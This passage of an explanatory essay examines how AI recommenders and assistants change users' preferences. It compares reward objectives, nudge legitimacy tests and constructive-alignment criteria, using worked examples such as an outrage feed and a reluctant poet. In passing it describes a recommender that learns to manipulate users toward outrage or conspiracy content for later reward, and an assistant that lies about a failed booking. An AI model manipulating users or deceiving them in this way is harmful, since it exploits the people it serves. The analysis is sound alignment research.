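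| Privileged reward | Scores every step by one state that the designer picks | Can use the person's best-informed judgement | Someone has to decide which state that is | None, though a harm penalty also relies on the designer's judgement |
| Unambiguous desirability | Allows only policies that every reachable user state scores at least as high as inaction | No version of the user is worse off by their own standards | Often allows nothing but inaction | None |

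The matches are approximate. For example, a fixed user model that scores only the items shown avoids the problem of the reluctant poet. The penalty on preference shifts that Carroll and colleagues tested in 2022 gives equal weight to real-time, initial and natural-shift rewards, and so to three versions of the user.

Real-time reward can even favor influence that the user would reject in every state. Suppose a user in an ordinary state gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, and in a changed state gives 25 and 20. The user prefers to be left alone in both states. But over ten steps, leaving the user alone earns 50, whereas influencing them at every step but the last earns 185, because a changed user rates both options higher.

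Privileged reward would work well if designers could find out what a person really wants. One tradition in philosophy appeals to an ideal observer, who is fully informed, impartial and calm. A related proposal in AI safety, coherent extrapolated volition, appeals to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody can put a person in such a state and ask what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that a model of informed preferences can account for people who discover what they wanted all along, but not for people whose informed preferences change.

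The next table shows what the objectives recommend over several steps in three examples. Bob and Diana start in their original states. In the clickbait example, inaction means showing ordinary news.

| Objective | Bob and Diana | Clickbait | Reluctant poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence | Avoid until the last step | Leave alone |
| Final | Influence | Avoid | Influence |
| Initial | Leave alone | Show | Influence |
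| Natural-shift | Leave alone | Show | Influence |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Avoid | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Show | Influence |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen state | Depends on the chosen state | Depends on the chosen state |
| Unambiguous desirability | Leave alone | Avoid | Leave alone |

Constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability avoid both the clickbait and the unhappy poet. But in all three examples they lead to the same result as doing nothing, so Diana stays on the sofa.

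### Acting only when every version of the user agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose unambiguous desirability as a way to allow good influence without having to define it. Write V_θ(π) for the total reward that a person in state θ would give to policy π, and π₀ for inaction. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

V_θ(π) ≥ V_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

where a state is reachable if at least one policy could lead to it. Inaction always passes. To get something better where possible, the system picks a policy that is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other permitted policy would be better for one version of the user without being worse for another. The rule never adds up the rewards of different versions, so they don't need a common scale.

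The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can talk Taylor into either career or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but all versions of Taylor agree that being stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. The rule doesn't determine which one, and Carroll and colleagues let the system choose arbitrarily. This gives the system a lot of influence over Taylor's life, even though the rule is designed to be cautious.

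With a feed, the rule usually has the opposite problem and permits too little. In the two-state example with a calm default, each outrage item that replaces a calm one lowers the feed's score by the standard of N, so the rule allows only calm items. Suppose the platform adds documentaries, which users click 60% of the time in N and 40% of the time in S. Ten documentaries beat ten calm items by both standards (6.0 to 5.0 in N and 4.0 to 3.0 in S), so the rule allows them. But it would forbid them if they scored below calm items by the standard of any reachable state, even one that the user could reach only through manipulation that the system never carries out. A system that can influence users in more ways therefore has to meet the standards of more hypothetical states.

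Unambiguous desirability also depends on what counts as inaction. Suppose the platform offers only calm and outrage items and picks between them at random by default. Ten random items score 3.5 by N and 5.5 by S. An all-calm feed now fails because it scores only 3.0 by S. Any feed that averages fewer than five calm items scores below the default by N, and any feed that averages more than five scores below it by S. The platform can therefore only keep the even mix, even though this moves nearly every user to S. When different versions of a user disagree this sharply, the rule keeps whatever default the designer chose.

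Kanwal and Tran object that such a rule would probably recommend inaction in most real settings. Carroll and colleagues agree that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that developers should consider whether to build a system at all if it has no unambiguously good action.

### Asking people before and after

Policymakers face a similar question about nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a test proposed by the nudge theorists Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. Under this test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would afterwards judge themselves better off, provided they had time to reflect, had the relevant evidence and reasoned without error.

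The test fails when a nudge changes what people value. Pettigrew imagines a government nudging someone who would rather remain child-free into adopting. The new parent grows so attached to the child that they are glad they were nudged. Their approval is sincere, but it exists only because of the nudge. Satisfaction surveys of a feed's users have the same weakness.

The obvious repair is to ask people both before and after. Unambiguous desirability extends this idea to many steps and many possible user states. Pettigrew shows that it can still go wrong, with a second person who values the two possible lives as follows:

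| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After deciding not to adopt | 120 | 128 |

This person prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so the nudge passes, even though it replaces a life worth 120 to the person living it with one worth 12. Unambiguous desirability would also allow the nudge, because no version of the person prefers to remain child-free. A feed that left people enjoying everything less could pass in the same way, as long as they still liked that feed a little better than the default.

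Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average across a person's selves. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, less than the 120 for remaining child-free, so the nudge is not legitimate. Under the same weights, the outrage feed also fails from the viewpoint of a user in N, scoring 3.5 against 5.0.

But the nudge that seemed wrong at first can also be acceptable under these weights. The person in that case initially values parenthood at 8 and a child-free life at 12, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 and remaining child-free scores 12. The present self would need about 97% of the weight to block the nudge. Pettigrew accepts this result, but it is worrying for recommenders, because the tastes a system creates in a user could be strong enough to outweigh the user's original ones.

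The weights are also hard to determine. Pettigrew suggests inferring them from what people say and from their past choices, but acknowledges that many people have never settled how much their future selves should count. A platform would infer them partly from choices that its own feed had shaped.

### Starting preferences and natural change

The best argument for protecting a user's starting preferences is that the system can't have created them. If the user later approves of how they have changed, that approval may itself result from the system's influence, so it is weak evidence that the influence was acceptable. A designer who protects the starting preferences doesn't have to decide whether that approval is genuine.

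This position resembles the "present-aim theory" of rationality that the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Carroll and colleagues summarise the theory as saying that people should act on their present aims and give no special weight to aims they will have later, and they consider it broadly equivalent to the initial-reward objective, perhaps with a new plan at each step. Parfit also discussed a self-interest theory, under which people should choose whatever serves their long-term good, even against their present wishes. Carroll and colleagues find no clear counterpart to this theory among their objectives, because "best in the long run" doesn't specify whose standard applies.

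Parfit also considered whether people could evaluate their lives as a whole, from no particular moment. He concluded that they couldn't in practice, because everyone makes their evaluations at some point in time. Carroll and colleagues describe their objectives as attempts at something like this, but they found it difficult even to settle on a reasonable evaluation, although the designer of an AI system stands outside the user's life and might seem better placed to make one.

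Starting preferences can also be bad or become outdated. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system strongly aligned to its users' historical preferences will become increasingly misaligned as the environment changes. The case for relying on starting preferences is therefore strongest over short periods, when a sudden change probably came from the system, and weakest over years.

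A system that respects natural change doesn't hold users' preferences fixed, and its designers don't have to judge which changes are good. A user who would have become interested in politics anyway gets political news, and the system gains nothing by speeding up the change. This approach is sensible if people's lives outside the feed are mostly going well. But Kanwal and Tran warn that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where the existing course leads towards addiction, discrimination or violence. Someone developing a gambling habit, for example, would be better off if the natural course were interrupted.

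### Judging how the change came about

Both positions compare states of the user, but we can also look at how the user got from one state to the other. Suppose two users move from N to S. One decided to follow politics more closely, asked the platform for angrier commentary and knew how to turn it off. The other came for calm items, but the platform showed them outrage because outrage had increased clicks in a test. If the two saw the same items and clicked in the same way, every objective in the table would give them the same score, but many people would say that the platform wronged only the second user.

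*Recognising the importance of preference change*, by Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. It also stresses that people have preferences about their own preferences and about how those preferences change. Someone who wants to enjoy classical music, for example, may be happy for a music service to help, but not want it to make them dislike everything else. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such wishes only indirectly. They suggest using reward functions that score the move from one user state to another, which would allow the two users in S to give different verdicts.

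An account of legitimate change also has to cover changes that a system prevents. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. A feed that showed duller items to keep its users from changing would fail this standard, even if it never deceived anyone.

Kanwal and Tran's proposal, constructive alignment, goes further than most in turning ideas about process into constraints. Besides limiting the amount of influence, they propose four other conditions:

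- *Inner coherence:* the system shouldn't create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- *Reflective endorsement:* the person, looking back from their final state, shouldn't strongly prefer that things had gone differently.
- *Epistemic integrity:* the system shouldn't, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences.
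- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The epistemic integrity criterion can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob makes his beliefs less accurate, whereas a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. Reflective endorsement treats the two cases alike, because both users are happy with the result. It also has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, since the system may have changed the user who is judging the result.

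Coherence has a loophole too. Suppose someone clicks on outrage but wants to be a calmer person. The system could reduce the conflict by showing less outrage, or by making the user stop caring about being calm. Kanwal and Tran intend the first, but their measure counts only how much the layers of preference disagree, so either change would count as an improvement. Once the user had settled into S, an outrage feed of only true stories could satisfy coherence, endorsement and epistemic integrity. The main remaining protections would be the influence budget and the person's future options.

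*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more a system can shape preferences, the stronger the need for disclosure, ways to contest or reverse the change, the person's considered endorsement, and measures of well-being that don't depend on engagement. In the two-state example, the move to S is permanent, so we can tell that it fails the reversibility condition without deciding whether N or S is better.

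Standards that judge influence by how it happens are easier to apply to a conversation than to a feed. An assistant that lies about a failed booking has clearly deceived someone. A feed works mostly by exposure, and people may come to like things because they have become familiar, without being given reasons or lied to. Accepting personalisation at sign-up is also weak consent, because neither the user nor the platform can know at that point where it will lead.

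### Influence that people come for

Some systems exist to change their users. Carroll and colleagues give educational assistants and therapy chatbots as examples. Kanwal and Tran note that societies deliberately shape preferences through moral and civic education, and treat smoking as a proper target for public health campaigns. On this view, a ban on influence would give up much of the good that AI systems could do and leave people subject to the other influences around them.

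Teaching and therapy usually have an agreed purpose, which a general feed lacks. A student who signs up for a statistics course has accepted a direction of change, can tell whether it is happening and can leave. A person who opens a video app for ten minutes hasn't asked it to improve them. If the platform alone decides what would be an improvement, its standard becomes the privileged reward, and it may choose one that suits its business. Carroll and colleagues stress that the difficulties they describe arise even for a developer who cares only about users' welfare, and that real developers are under economic pressure that often conflicts with that welfare.

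The case for allowing a recommender to steer a user seems clearest when the user has explicitly asked for it. Someone who asks for help reading more long articles has named the change they want, and the platform can check from time to time whether they still want it. The request doesn't give the system permission to change other things about them in the process, such as their politics.

### When every ordering influences someone

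Several of these positions depend on a comparison with what would have happened without the system. A platform can object that no such baseline exists, because it has to put something at the top of the page and whatever it puts there will influence people. Kanwal and Tran hold that systems which structure interaction are never neutral, and that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

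The usual candidates for a neutral feed support the objection. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and in the 2020 experiment on Facebook, people who were given one saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. A random feed reflects whatever people have chosen to upload. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues defined inaction as showing ordinary news, because a site that ranks by upvotes would probably show it by default, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. They still find the idea of inaction useful for analysis, and say designers should be more cautious about influence where it is especially hard to define inaction.

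As the objection shows, a platform can't avoid responsibility by choosing a neutral ordering, but some orderings can still be more acceptable than others. Pettigrew discusses a cafeteria menu, which must list something first. If most customers want to eat healthily but give in to temptation, listing the healthy dishes first helps them do what they already want. Listing the most profitable dish first also influences them, but for a reason unrelated to their aims, so they could reasonably object to that menu and not to the other.

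Some judgments about influence don't require a neutral feed. The test for exploited user tampering compares two recommenders that both influence people, only one of which could have learned to do so for the sake of later reward. Deception can also be identified without a neutral feed, since a false statement about a booking is false whatever the default was. Where a baseline is unavoidable, designers can try several. In the two-state example without drift, the outrage feed puts more users in S than either a calm or a random feed would, but the size of the gap depends on which baseline is used.

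Kanwal and Tran conclude that the requirements on a system should grow with its influence. A system whose effects are small and brief may need no model of how people change. A system that stays with its users for years, adapts to each one and affects what they come to want should meet a much higher standard, even if nobody can say what those users would have been like without it.
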